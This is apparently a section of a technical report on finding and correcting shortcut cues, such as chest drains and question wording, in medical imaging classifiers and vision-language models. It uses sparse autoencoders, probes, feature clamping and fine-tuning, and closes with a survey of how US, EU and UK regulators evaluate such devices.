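The ranking in step 2 depends on the data and the encoder, not on what the classifier does. For a linear classifier, the auditor can also calculate how much each feature contributes to the answer. If the classifier's score is **u** · **x** + *c*, and **d**ⱼ is the direction of feature *j*, then

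score = *c* + **u** · **b**_pre + Σⱼ *z*ⱼ(**u** · **d**ⱼ) + **u** · (**x** − **x̂**)

A flagged feature with a large value of *z*ⱼ(**u** · **d**ⱼ) is a strong candidate for a shortcut. The last term is the part of the score that the SAE failed to reconstruct. If it is large, the features do not fully account for the model's answer. A VLM that generates text has many layers between the feature and the answer, so its output can't be split into a simple sum like this, and the auditor has to switch features off and see what changes.

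### Features found in medical models

*Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues, 2025) is the largest published SAE study of a radiology VLM. It examines MAIRA-2, Microsoft's report-writing model. The researchers trained a Matryoshka SAE with 16,384 features on the middle layer of MAIRA-2's language model, using cases from MIMIC-CXR. GPT-4o proposed a name for each feature from 50 text examples, half of which activated the feature. To test each name, a language model used it to predict whether the feature would be active on up to 200 other examples. The researchers scored these predictions with F1, which combines the share of predicted activations that were real with the share of real activations that were predicted. Guessing would score about 0.5.

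Only 288 features (1.8%) scored above 0.75, and 7,500 (46%) scored below 0.5. The best names covered diseases, devices and writing style. A feature for the placement or removal of chest tubes scored 0.96, and one for the word "however" scored 0.93. Many weak features shared the same vague name. For example, 17 were named for comparing current and earlier images.

The chest-tube feature shows that MAIRA-2 represents tubes, but the feature may respond to text about tubes rather than to tubes in the radiograph. GPT-4o worked without the images because its ability to read X-rays was in doubt. The activations also covered the radiologist's actual report, which often mentions tubes. The researchers kept only the last of each image's 1,369 tokens. On average, that left about 219 of the 3,358 tokens in a case, at most three from images. This SAE is better suited to finding shortcuts in the text inputs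 than to finding a drain or scanner noise in the image.

Renzulli and colleagues showed MedGemma the radiographs that most activated each MedCLIP feature. MedGemma named what the images had in common, then tried to use that name to identify activating images in a balanced set. Its accuracy exceeded 70% for 21 distinct names, compared with two for the raw numbers in MedCLIP's embedding. Accuracy fell when the researchers shuffled the names among the features, so the names were not arbitrary.

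The improvement over the raw numbers is less clear when measured by how evenly each feature's correlations are spread over the dataset's disease labels. Renzulli and colleagues found an average entropy of 2.25 bits for SAE features and 2.38 bits for the raw numbers, equivalent to being linked equally to 4.8 and 5.2 labels. The comparison also doesn't establish whether neurons are worth reading, because the raw numbers come from the network's final embedding, while Tigges and colleagues study units inside its layers.

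Several of the 21 names mix disease and treatment. One describes severe right-sided pneumothorax with "multiple lines/tubes in place". An auditor looking for the drain shortcut could not tell from this name whether the feature responds to the lung, the tubes or the combination. MedGemma wrote and tested the names, and no medical expert checked them.

In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on a biomedical vision encoder, BiomedParse, and a general one, DINOv3. They used 909,873 image slices from 1,844 CT and MRI scans. For each encoder, they selected the 250 features most specific to particular organs. One copy of MedGemma-27B described each feature from five images and their recorded details, such as scan type and the patient's age. A second copy was given the same images and ranked the feature's description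 against four others.

The true description came first for 170 of DINOv3's features and 141 of BiomedParse's, compared with about 50 expected by chance. The test was fairly easy because the wrong descriptions came from other features, which might concern a different organ or type of scan. The judge also saw the images that had produced the description, so the result does not show that the description holds for new images. The dataset contained only normal anatomy, so the study provides little evidence about how SAEs represent disease.

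In *CXR-LanIC*, Tang, Zhong and colleagues (2025) looked inside a chest X-ray classifier trained on five findings. They used transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict one set of activations from another. From 1.5 million candidates, they kept 5,000 patterns, including 400 for devices and 500 for artefacts. Those 900 would be obvious ones to check for shortcuts in an audit. However, one of the filters used to select patterns favoured those relevant to the diagnoses, which could have removed shortcuts with no medical meaning. The transcoders also received the text of the radiology reports, so some patterns may reflect the reports' wording rather than anything visible in the X-rays.

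| Study | Model tested | Result | Who named and judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouzid and colleagues | MAIRA-2, a VLM that generates text | 288 of 16,384 features scored above 0.75 | GPT-4o, from text only |
| Renzulli and colleagues | MedCLIP's image encoder | 21 names above 70% accuracy, from a dictionary of 8,192 | MedGemma |
| Wesp and colleagues | Two vision encoders | 170 and 141 of 250 selected features | Two copies of MedGemma-27B |
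| Tang and colleagues | Image classifier | 5,000 patterns kept from 1.5 million | Researchers filtered the patterns; naming and radiologist review were only planned |

The counts are not comparable because each study selected and scored features differently. They also do not measure how well the methods find shortcuts, because none of these studies checked the features against a known shortcut.

### Goodfire's chest-drain experiment

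Goodfire's *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) contains the fullest test of an SAE on a known medical shortcut. The researchers created the drain shortcut by choosing which CheXpert radiographs to train on. Of 1,152 patients, 576 had both a pneumothorax and a drain, and 576 had neither. The drain predicted the diagnosis perfectly, so training on these labels could not teach the model to rely on the lung rather than the drain. The model was a linear classifier on a frozen RAD-DINO encoder.

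The test set had 100 patients, 25 for each combination of pneumothorax and drain. The classifier's worst-group accuracy was 33.3%, compared with 56.0% for the same kind of classifier trained on balanced groups.

The researchers then trained an SAE with 12,288 features on RAD-DINO's output, with 64 features active at a time. They kept the 120 features whose peak activation best separated the training images with a pneumothorax from those without. For each feature, Claude Opus 5.5 received the five training radiographs that activated it most strongly, with the active areas highlighted. Claude, which had no drain labels, described the highlighted structure and scored it from 0 (evidence of pneumothorax) to 10 (clearly spurious).

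It gave 38 features a score of 8 or more. They included features for drains crossing the chest, ECG leads, text printed at the top of the image, and the black edge at the bottom. In a second run, the prompt included the fact that every pneumothorax patient in the training data had a drain, and asked how specifically each feature marked a tube or line. That run selected 24 features, 18 of which were among the 38.

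To correct the classifier, the researchers turned the flagged features into directions in activation space:

1. They took 600 other radiographs, 150 for each combination of pneumothorax and drain, and scored each one by how strongly it activated the flagged features.
2. Among patients with the same diagnosis, they treated the top 40% as having the cue and the bottom 40% as not having it, and discarded the rest.
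3. They paired images from the top and bottom, which gave 240 pairs, and averaged the differences between their embeddings to get a direction **v**.
4. They added further directions that captured the main ways in which the pairs' differences varied.

They then trained a new classifier with a penalty for relying on these directions. For a linear classifier with weights **u** and a single direction, the simplest version is

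loss = ordinary loss + λ(**u** · **v**)²

The penalty pushes the classifier's sensitivity to **v** towards zero but leaves the information in the embedding. Although the training images still linked drains perfectly to the disease, several versions of the correction matched or exceeded the 56.0% achieved by balanced training. Features from the general prompt worked about as well as those from the prompt about tubes.

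### What the experiment proves

The experiment is good evidence that a language model can identify which SAE features represent drains, and that the resulting directions capture what the classifier was relying on. Penalising those directions helped the worst group, which should not have happened if they had captured something unrelated. A direction calculated from real drain labels also lay almost entirely within the space spanned by the flagged features' directions.

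The Goodfire result is weaker evidence that an SAE would find a shortcut in a hospital's own model. In the Goodfire training set, a perfect drain detector would also separate the two diagnoses perfectly, so drain features were bound to rank near the top. If a cue appeared in 20% of patients with pneumothorax and 10% of patients without it, even a perfect detector of that cue would have an AUROC of only 0.55 for the diagnosis, and its feature could easily rank outside the top 120 of 12,288.

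The prompt also helped by listing medical devices, image borders, printed text and patient positioning as examples of spurious cues. It never mentioned drains, but the list covers drains, ECG leads and borders. The language model therefore did not have to infer that a device might be a shortcut, and the result does not show whether it would flag a kind of cue that the prompt did not list.

The correction also relied partly on drain labels. The researchers used them to balance the 600 radiographs and to choose settings, including the number of directions, on a validation set. The balancing matters because if every pneumothorax patient among the 600 had a drain, as in the training set, the top and bottom 40% of that group would both have drains, and the difference between them would reflect something other than drains. A hospital without drain labels could flag the features but could not repeat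 the correction in this form.

The 56.0% has a standard error of about 10 percentage points, as in the earlier example of 25 patients. The researchers averaged three training runs, but this does not add patients. A small lead over balanced training is therefore weak evidence that the correction works better, and even the improvement from 33.3% to 56.0% is uncertain. The lowest of four noisy results also tends to be too low. For example, a classifier with a true accuracy of 65% in every group would score about 55% in its worst group on average. Still, 56% is close to guessing on a yes-or-no question, so neither balanced training nor the correction produced a classifier that a hospital could use.

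The test groups differed only in pneumothorax and drains, so the results do not show whether the classifier also relied on ECG leads or image borders. Those two features are more interesting than the drains, because anyone looking through the training images would soon notice that every pneumothorax patient had a drain. The ranking used only the diagnosis labels and the encoder, so it would have produced the same 38 features even if the classifier ignored all of them. They were only possible shortcuts until the researchers retrained the classifier.

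The tested system was also much simpler than a VLM. In a VLM, the cue could come from the text, or the language model could combine image features in ways that a linear penalty on the encoder's output does not constrain.

### Split and misnamed features

An SAE may split one finding across many features. *Auditing Clinical Concept Fragmentation in Sparse Medical Vision–Language Representations* measures this with a Concept Fragmentation Score, the effective number of features per clinical concept. On held-out MIMIC-CXR cases, the score was 76.9 for a comparison method that matched individual features to a medical vocabulary. A new training method, which matched all the features active in a case to the medical terms in its report, reduced the score to 22.3 without worsening reconstruction. The score of 76.9 is specific to the comparison method, so an ordinary SAE may split concepts more or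 less.

Even 22 features per concept would complicate an audit. An auditor who switches off one of 22 drain features may see no change and wrongly clear the model. Each feature of a split concept may also be only weakly linked to the diagnosis and so rank low. The other studies also show signs of splitting. Among the 61 best-scoring features in MAIRA-2, Bouzid and colleagues found seven apparent repetitions, including two features for atelectasis. In the Goodfire experiment, 24 of the 120 features marked tubes or lines, although some may have represented different devices or positions.

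Fel and colleagues mention a related fault called feature absorption, in which a feature's detector learns not to activate when another feature that usually accompanies it is present. A "drain" feature might then be inactive in images where a more specific feature, such as "drain with collapsed lung", activates instead. The auditor would find the "drain" feature active mostly in patients without a pneumothorax and underestimate the link between drains and the disease.

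Automatically generated feature names can also mislead. In MAIRA-2, the names tended to be too broad. They matched most of the examples that activated the feature, but also many that did not. A name based only on the strongest activations can miss what a feature does at lower levels, where it may still affect the answer.

A convincing name for a feature does not show that the model has learned anything. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) warns that SAEs and other tools can produce plausible explanations for networks with random weights. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon. A standard analysis of the salmon's brain scans found apparent responses because it ran many comparisons without correcting for chance. Méloux and colleagues recommend testing each explanation against a specific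 alternative.

As with probes, an auditor can check SAE features by repeating the whole procedure on an encoder with random weights. Wesp and colleagues did this for part of their study. Their SAEs reconstructed up to 91.5% of the variation in a random encoder's embeddings, about as much as for some trained encoders. But classifiers that used the random encoder's features to recognise anatomy reached an AUROC of only 0.61 to 0.65. Accurate reconstruction is therefore not evidence that the features are meaningful. The researchers left the random encoder out of the naming test, so it is unknown how many of its features would have received a convincing name.

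### Cues that the dictionary lacks

An SAE can leave out a cue altogether. Take a pattern that adds a vector of length *c* to the activation, in a direction that no other feature uses. If its feature has strength *z*, the pattern's share of the loss is

(*c* − *z*)² + λ*z*

This is smallest at *z* = *c* − λ/2, or at zero if *c* is less than λ/2. The SAE therefore misses any pattern weaker than λ/2, even if it appears in half of the images and predicts the disease. An SAE that keeps only the *k* largest features can also miss a faint pattern, because other features in the image may take all *k* places.

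The SAE's dictionary could easily lack a feature for scanner noise. Even if it had one, the highlighted areas, like a heat map of the same cue, might show nothing that a person or a language model could name. An SAE audit is therefore most likely to miss the cues that people cannot see, which are the ones for which an internal tool is most needed.

Wesp and colleagues found a simpler gap when they searched for CT images of an elderly patient's abdomen, using matching features chosen by a language model. BiomedParse's dictionary had no feature for the abdomen in CT alone, so the search used features that mixed CT and MRI and returned images of the chest. DINOv3's dictionary had three suitable features, and the search returned images of the abdomen.

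For a cue with labels, such as the scanner model, an auditor can check whether the SAE misses information by training a probe on its reconstruction error, **x** − **x̂**. If the probe can identify the scanner model, the SAE has left out at least some of that information.

### SAEs compared with simple probes

When labels for the cue exist, a probe on the original activations is usually the better detector, because an SAE loses some of the information in them. In Wesp and colleagues' study, the selected SAEs kept 90.2% of the AUROC of BiomedParse's full embeddings and 93.0% of DINOv3's, which works out to about 0.82 and 0.85 instead of 0.91. Since guessing scores 0.5, the SAEs lost roughly a fifth and a sixth of the performance above chance. The tasks were about anatomy, and the loss could be larger for a faint cue.

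Shone and Dunlap tested reading neurons directly in language models. Selected neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

In the Goodfire experiment on correcting a shortcut, a single direction, calculated as the average difference between images with and without a labelled drain, closed most of the gap to balanced training. Using up to eight directions from SAE features did somewhat better. However, eight directions also worked better than one when the researchers formed the pairs from drain labels, so the advantage may come from the number of directions and not from the SAE. A hospital that already suspects drains could probably achieve as much by labelling a few hundred radiographs as by training an SAE, and it could use the same labels to measure worst-group accuracy.

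## Confirming and correcting a suspected shortcut

If a probe can detect a drain from the model's activations, or an SAE feature seems to mark drains, the drain is only a suspected shortcut. To confirm that the model relies on it, the auditor has to alter the drain signal and check whether the diagnosis changes.

### From a readable cue to a changed diagnosis

The table lists four kinds of evidence for a drain shortcut, from weakest to strongest. Each needs a control, because almost any disturbance changes some of a model's answers.

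| Evidence | Test | Control |
|---|---|---|
| The cue is readable | A probe predicts drains from the activations | Shuffle the drain labels within each diagnosis and retrain the probe |
| The output is sensitive to the cue | A small step along the drain direction raises the pneumothorax score | Take steps of the same length in random directions |
| Removing the cue internally changes the output | Switching off the drain features lowers the score | Switch off random features that are about as active |
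| Editing the cue in the image changes the diagnosis | Erasing the drain turns a positive answer negative, although the lung looks the same | Erase an equally large area elsewhere in the chest |

Suppose erasing the drain changes 30 of 100 diagnoses. If erasing a similar area elsewhere changes 25, the drain probably matters little, but if erasing that other area changes only three, the model very likely relies on the drain. A radiologist should also check that the edits haven't erased the edge of the collapsed lung, since a good model should change its answer in that case too.

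Two common ways to remove a cue inside the model are ablation and patching. Ablation sets a component to zero or to its average value. Patching replaces the component's value with its value from another run, such as a run on the same radiograph without the drain. Patching tends to keep the value realistic, whereas zero may be a value the component rarely takes.

Removing a component inside the model gives weaker evidence than editing the image because the component may carry some disease signal along with the cue. A null result is also hard to interpret because other components may carry the same cue, as Muhumuza and Kalenzi suggest for their corner-text head. An image edit, such as the ink dots Janizek and colleagues drew on generated skin, doesn't require locating the cue inside the model. But for a cue that is hard to edit cleanly, such as scanner noise, internal removal may be the best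 evidence available.

### One feature and 158 changed answers

*PSF-Med* contains a detailed example of internal removal in a medical VLM that generates text. The cue is the wording of the question. Sadanandan and Behzadan first reworded questions while keeping the image the same, which is the text equivalent of editing a cue in an image without changing the disease. MedGemma-4B's answers changed, which is the strongest evidence that wording affected its output. They then looked for the part of the model responsible.

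They collected 158 pairs of questions from MIMIC-CXR that meant the same but received opposite answers about the same image. They ran both versions through a ready-made SAE, trained on the general-purpose Gemma model, at layer 17 of MedGemma's 34. Feature 3818 consistently showed one of the largest changes between the two versions.

To test its effect, they used the margin between the two possible answers, which is positive when the model favours "yes":

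*m* = log *P*(yes) − log *P*(no)

They then removed only the feature's change from the activation **x** for the reworded question:

**x**_patched = **x**_reworded − (*f*_reworded − *f*_original)**d**

Here *f* is the feature's strength and **d** is its direction. The share of the margin that this restores is

recovery = (*m*_patched − *m*_reworded) / (*m*_original − *m*_reworded)

In one case, "Is there pleural effusion?" had a margin of 8.75, and "Is pleural fluid present?" had a margin of −0.625. The feature rose from 0 on the first question to 268 on the second. Patching raised the second margin to 2.0, recovering 28% of the difference (2.625 / 9.375), and the answer returned to "yes".

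Across all 158 pairs, the patch recovered an average of 45% of the margin. It fully reversed 23 flips (15%), but recovered less than a quarter of the margin in 43 pairs. Average recovery was similar across diseases, between 40% and 48%, as one would expect from a feature that responds to wording.

As a control, the researchers patched 158 pairs with consistent answers. The margin moved by an average of only 0.03, compared with 1.31 in the flip cases. This control is weaker than it looks because the patch subtracts only the feature's change, and there was usually nothing to subtract. In a later check, the feature changed in just three of 30 consistent pairs. Subtracting a random vector of the same length from the flip cases would have been a fairer comparison.

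A broader test gives better evidence. The researchers clamped the feature to zero for every question, and did the same with a control feature that was about as active on average. They also tried rewriting each question as "Is [finding] present in this chest radiograph?", which requires no access to the model's internals.

| Change to MedGemma-4B | Questions with a flipped answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
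| None | 15.6% | 78.2% |
| Control feature set to zero | 15.4% | 78.1% |
| Feature 3818 set to zero | 10.8% | 76.9% |
| Questions rewritten | 12.4% | 77.6% |
| Feature 3818 set to zero and questions rewritten | 9.2% | 76.1% |

Clamping feature 3818 reduced flips by 31% and lowered accuracy by 1.3 percentage points. Swapping in another patient's radiograph changed 32.4% of answers after clamping, up from 30.8% before, so the model did not become more consistent by ignoring the image. On PadChest, clamping reduced flips from 42.4% to 33.8%. The feature is not the only cause, since clamping any one of four other features that changed a lot between versions also reduced flips by at least 18%.

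Better rewriting rules might work as well as clamping. The researchers ran the model without randomness, so it would have given the same answer to both versions of a question if the rules had turned them into the same prompt. But the rules left 12% of questions unchanged.

It is also unclear what the feature represents. *PSF-Med* describes it as a response to formal wording, with a strength of at most 50 for questions such as "Does this show X?". In a follow-up study, Sadanandan and Behzadan measured 296 for "Does this show pneumothorax?" and 0 for "Can you exclude pneumothorax?", and concluded that the feature distinguishes questions about presence from questions about absence. Neither description explains why it was 0 for "Is there pleural effusion?". Clamping the feature has the same effect whatever it is called, but without a reliable description an auditor can't predict which questions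 will cause trouble. Nor has anyone shown that formal wording accompanied negative answers in MedGemma's training data, so the model's sensitivity to wording is confirmed, but a shortcut is not.

### Using the finding to guide fine-tuning

In that follow-up, *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026), the researchers retrained a small part of the model. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and trains small additions to them. The researchers put these additions in layers 15 to 19, around the feature, and trained them on 500 pairs of questions. The loss had two parts:

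loss = difference between the two answers' probabilities + error against the correct answer

The second part was essential because, with only the first, the model learned to answer "Yes" to every question, which made its answers consistent but useless.

With both parts, flips fell from 23 to 7 of 158 test questions (14.6% to 4.4%), and the average difference in margin fell from 1.63 to 0.33. Accuracy fell from 84.2% to 82.3%, or three fewer correct answers. On a balanced set of 250 PadChest questions, flips fell from 13.6% to 7.8%.

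The researchers then checked whether the feature's location had been a good guide. All three choices of layers eliminated flips on a separate validation set, but they reduced the difference in margin by different amounts:

| Layers trained | Average difference in margin |
|---|---|
| None | 1.87 |
| 0 to 10 | 0.26 |
| 15 to 19 | 0.38 |
| 25 to 33 | 0.70 |

Retraining the early layers worked best, so the layer where a fault is easiest to see is not necessarily the best one to retrain. Most of the improvement probably came from training on pairs of reworded questions, which a developer could have done without finding feature 3818.

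### Four ways to correct a model

The most direct correction is to change the training data. For the drain shortcut, a developer could add images of untreated patients with a pneumothorax and treated patients whose lung has re-expanded, until drains no longer predict the diagnosis. This requires drain labels, enough patients from these two rare groups, and full retraining.

A developer can also retrain with a penalty. If a mask **m** marks the pixels that show the cue, the penalty can discourage sensitivity to those pixels:

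penalty = ‖**m** ∘ ∇ₓ log *P*(*y* | **x**)‖²

The symbol ∘ means multiplication pixel by pixel. A cue without a location, such as brightness, needs a penalty on a concept direction **v** instead, as in Goodfire's correction of its drain classifier. For a model that is not linear, the gradient takes the place of the classifier's weights:

penalty = (∇*S*(**a**) · **v**)²

Guiding a model towards the right area is not a reliable substitute. *CheXthought* (2026) describes a chest X-ray VLM trained on where radiologists looked. The training did not make the model's Grad-CAM maps more like the radiologists' gaze (the average correlation went from 0.083 to −0.004), although such maps are a doubtful guide to what a VLM uses.

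The third option, removing a direction, needs no retraining. If **v** has length 1 and *c* is the average value of **a** · **v** in images without the cue, the corrected activation is

**a**′ = **a** − (**a** · **v** − *c*)**v**

Every image then has the same value along **v**. This can worsen predictions for images in which the direction carries real information. *Reactive Model Correction* (2024) proposes removing the direction only under set conditions, such as when the cue is present and the model predicts a particular class. In its example, a classifier relies on striped hurdles to recognise horses, but suppressing stripes everywhere would also make zebras harder to recognise.

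Finally, a developer can adjust features while the model runs, as in the clamping experiment. This is easy to reverse, but it requires running the SAE alongside the model, which added about 2% to the running time for MedGemma-4B.

### Detection and correction on medical images

Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, tested a complete procedure on image classifiers and on a model that reads heart tracings (ECGs). None of the models was a VLM. The procedure has four steps:

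1. Take the cases with one diagnosis and calculate how much each neuron contributed to the output. Group cases, or neurons, with similar patterns, and have a person inspect the unusual groups.
2. Fit a concept direction to the cases in a suspicious group. Rank the remaining cases along it, have a person check the highest-ranked ones, and refit the direction with the corrected labels.
3. Correct the model with a penalty or by removing the direction.
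4. Retest it on normal cases and on cases with the cue added to every class.

The first step revealed plasters and rulers in skin images and pacemakers in chest radiographs, among other cues. But a shortcut does not always appear as an unusual group. When the researchers added noise to half of the ECGs for one heart condition, those cases formed a large, ordinary-looking group. A brightness change in radiographs showed up when they grouped images but was hard to recognise from individual neurons. The researchers eventually found every cue they considered, but they knew what to look for, so the result does not show how often they would find unknown shortcuts.

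The second step can reduce labelling work. In VGG16, a convolutional classifier, a direction at the tenth convolutional layer separated images with pacemakers from those without at an AUROC of 0.98, compared with 0.91 for the best single neuron. At the fourth layer, the AUROC was only 0.70, so the choice of layer matters. The ranking also revealed pacemakers that were missing from the existing labels.

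The researchers planted shortcuts to compare corrections. In one experiment, they added a black circle, like the edge of a microscope's view, to 20% of melanoma images. The table gives accuracy on normal test images, then accuracy when every test image had the circle.

| Correction | VGG16 | ResNet50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% / 25% | 87% / 28% | 81% / 27% |
| Penalty on the marked pixels | 82% / 73% | 84% / 51% | 77% / 59% |
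| Penalty on the direction | 82% / 64% | 86% / 76% | 81% / 31% |
| Direction removed from every image | 42% / 58% | 82% / 59% | 81% / 30% |
| Direction removed only under set conditions | 84% / 59% | 87% / 60% | 81% / 30% |

No correction method worked best for all three models. Removing the direction from every image halved VGG16's accuracy on normal images, but removing it only from selected images avoided nearly all of that loss. Methods that used a direction barely helped on the vision transformer, the design closest to the encoders in current VLMs.

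An internal measurement would not have revealed this failure. In a similar experiment, the researchers brightened some radiographs of enlarged hearts. The penalty reduced the transformer's sensitivity along the brightness direction from 0.38 to 0.00, but a value near zero was almost guaranteed because the measurement used the same kind of direction that the penalty had suppressed. The edited images showed that the shortcut was still there, as accuracy on them rose only from 25% to 31%, compared with 80% on images of normal brightness.

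### Steering chest X-ray reports

Nooralahzadeh, Gundersen and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Boosts, Specific Suppressors*, adjusted SAE features in three VLMs that write chest X-ray reports: RadVLM, LLaVA-Rad and CheXOne. The adjustments were meant to reduce errors in general, not to target a known shortcut.

At each of four layers, they shortlisted about 500 features whose activity differed most between reports with many errors and reports with few. They switched off each feature in turn on 100 validation cases and counted the errors with GREEN, an automatic tool that compares a generated report with the radiologist's. If switching a feature off reduced errors, they suppressed it in the final system. If doing so increased errors, they doubled the feature's strength. With **z** as the original features and **z**′ as the adjusted ones, the new activation is

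**h**′ = **h** + α[decode(**z**′) − decode(**z**)]

Only the difference between the two reconstructions enters the model, so the SAE's reconstruction error cancels out. The setting α controls the strength of the change.

A composite of four report-quality scores rose by 5.4% for RadVLM, 7.2% for LLaVA-Rad and 17.0% for CheXOne, relative to each model's starting score. But the error counts for RadVLM on 3,314 test cases are less encouraging:

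| Type of error | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed finding | 7,888 | 7,234 | −654 |
| False finding | 5,305 | 6,417 | +1,112 |
| Wrong location or severity | 1,921 | 2,161 | +240 |
| Wrong or missing comparison | 265 | 202 | −63 |
| Total | 15,379 | 16,014 | +635 |

The score can rise while errors increase because of how GREEN calculates it:

GREEN = correct findings / (correct findings + errors)

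A report with one correct finding and three errors scores 1/4. If steering recovers a missed finding but adds two false ones, the report has two correct findings and four errors, and its score rises to 1/3. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm each type of error does. On a second dataset, IU-Xray, the same settings reduced missed findings by 850 and total errors by 713, so the trade-off also depends on the patients.

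The screening results suggest that some of the selected features had no specific role. At one layer, 450 of the 500 features reduced severity errors when switched off individually, and at another, 494 increased false findings. When nearly every feature has the same effect, the cause may be the disturbance from switching off any feature. Switching off random features from outside the shortlist would test this.

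### How a correction can fail

A correction may remove real signs of disease, as probably happened in VGG16, and the way auditors calculate the direction can contribute to this. Pahde and colleagues recommend calculating it from the covariance between the activations and the cue label. For a cue that is either present or absent, this equals the difference between the average activations with and without the cue. Auditors have to calculate that difference within each diagnosis to keep out disease signal, as in the drain example.

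The model may also switch to a second shortcut. Patients with a chest drain often have ECG leads too, so a model that can no longer use the drain may rely on the leads. The correction would then appear to succeed in a test that edits only drains, even though untreated patients would be no better off. A cue can also remain in the activations in a form that the original probe or direction does not detect.

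### Retesting a corrected model

A corrected model is in effect a new model, and it needs a new audit on patients whom nobody used to find the shortcut or tune the correction:

- Measure sensitivity and false alarms again in all four combinations of disease and cue. Check the decision threshold too, because a correction can shift every score.
- Repeat the image edits and their controls. These tests do not depend on the direction that the correction used.
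- Train new probes for the cue, including a nonlinear one, at several layers.
- Test the other diseases the model reports, since the correction may have damaged them.
- Search for other cues again, starting with those that tend to accompany the first one.
- For a VLM, repeat the image swaps and reworded questions with the same inputs as in the clinic.
- Test at another hospital, preferably one where the cue is less common among patients with the disease.

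A correction that looks successful can still fail the last test. *PSF-Med* also reports a version of MedGemma-4B with LoRA in all 34 layers. On MIMIC-CXR, this version changed its answer for 3.3% of rewordings, compared with 6.7% for the original model. But on PadChest, its accuracy was 40.0%, compared with the original model's 59.0%.

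## What regulators require and where internal evidence could fit

A manufacturer that corrects a shortcut may have to convince a regulator that the new version is safe. Regulators in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom judge imaging models mainly by their results. Their binding rules don't require manufacturers to submit findings about activations, neurons or features, although EU law gives independent assessors a limited right to inspect a model.

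| | United States | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | Safety and effectiveness for the intended use, or equivalence to a device already on the market | Clinical evidence for the intended use; from August 2028, also appropriate accuracy and robustness under the AI Act | Clinical evidence that the device performs as intended |
| Subgroups and bias | Draft guidance: test representative populations and address bias | From August 2028: check the data for bias and, where appropriate, state performance for specific groups | No AI-specific rule; advisory principles recommend testing important subgroups |
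| Transparency | Draft guidance: describe the model's architecture | From August 2028: document the model's general logic and help users interpret its output | Instructions for safe use; advisory principles cover the model's logic "when available" |
| Later changes | A plan agreed in advance can cover specified changes | An assessor reviews significant changes; the AI Act also allows changes agreed in advance | An assessor reviews significant changes to higher-risk devices |
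| Evidence from inside the model | Not required | Not required, but an assessor can ask for access as a last resort | Not required |

### United States

The FDA published draft guidance on AI-enabled device software in January 2025, and it was still a draft in October 2026 (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). The agency's top priorities for the 2027 fiscal year include finalising this guidance and drafting guidance on generative AI. FDA guidance, even when final, makes recommendations that are not legally binding.

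Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care* summarises what the FDA expects from developers: a clear account of the model's architecture, validation across representative populations, early attention to bias, and monitoring after launch. From the account of the architecture, a reviewer might learn that a model has a vision encoder with 12 layers, but not whether those layers respond to the lung or the chest drain.

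The FDA first finalised its guidance on predetermined change control plans in December 2024, adding a section on version control (RAPS, 2024). The current version is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (FDA, 2025). According to the law firm Knobbe Martens, such a plan describes what the manufacturer will change and how it will assess each change. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission. For example, a plan for a pneumothorax model might allow retraining on images from new scanners, provided that sensitivity in untreated patients stays above a set minimum.

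For generative AI there is only a discussion paper, which the FDA released on 18 August 2026. FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the page that introduces it, states that the paper is neither guidance nor a proposed change of policy. As Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, explains, the paper ranks the risk of a device on two scales: how independently it acts, and how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be. The FDA would then evaluate the finished device in two stages:

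1. Benchmarking tests the device's knowledge, analysis and safety on reusable datasets.
2. Clinical confirmation tests it in realistic conditions, for example on past patients' data, by running it in the background without affecting care, or in a prospective study.

Sponsors would fix the tests, scoring rules and acceptance criteria in advance, according to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026). This would make it harder to choose a favourable measure afterwards, but the benchmark could still be flawed. The models in Asadi and colleagues' study kept most of their benchmark accuracy without any images. A VLM could therefore pass the first stage partly by relying on the wording of the questions, unless the plan includes a test without images.

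The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before approval in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz notes that the agency has suggested this trade before but has been reluctant to make it. The trade is risky for models that may rely on hidden shortcuts, because monitoring can reveal a missed pneumothorax only if a doctor later diagnoses it and somebody connects the diagnosis to the model's earlier answer.

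Many manufacturers will build on another company's foundation model. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* describes the discussion paper's suggestion of a voluntary file in which that company could confidentially give the FDA details of the model's architecture, the origin of its training data and the company's commitments about updates. Filing would not authorise the model for any use, and Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports that the device's sponsor would still have to demonstrate safety and effectiveness. The file could include an encoder audit, but the audit would not show how the finished device uses the encoder.

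### Imaging VLMs that regulators have authorised

The FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component by autumn 2026, but none that used generative AI, a government spokesperson told MedTech Dive. None of them is therefore a VLM that writes reports or answers questions, though some could still have an encoder that learned from images and text together. In September 2026, the FDA cleared a possible example, a chest X-ray product from DeepHealth that uses a foundation model to detect and locate suspected abnormalities (Imaging Technology News, *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth*, 2026). That model may not be a VLM, because not all foundation models are, and an ordinary detector can also mark findings on an image.

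Several report-drafting products have an FDA "breakthrough" designation, which gives a company more contact with the agency and faster review but does not permit sales. Aidoc received one in June 2026 for a product that would draft chest X-ray reports covering more than 100 findings (Reuter, 2026, *Aidoc wins breakthrough nod for AI that reads chest X-rays*). Harrison.ai announced another in late November for a product that is still investigational. According to the company's release, *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026), 16% of breakthrough devices have reached authorisation. Like MAIRA-2, Harrison.ai's product combines the current image with earlier images, earlier reports and the patient's history, so an audit would need to test these inputs together.

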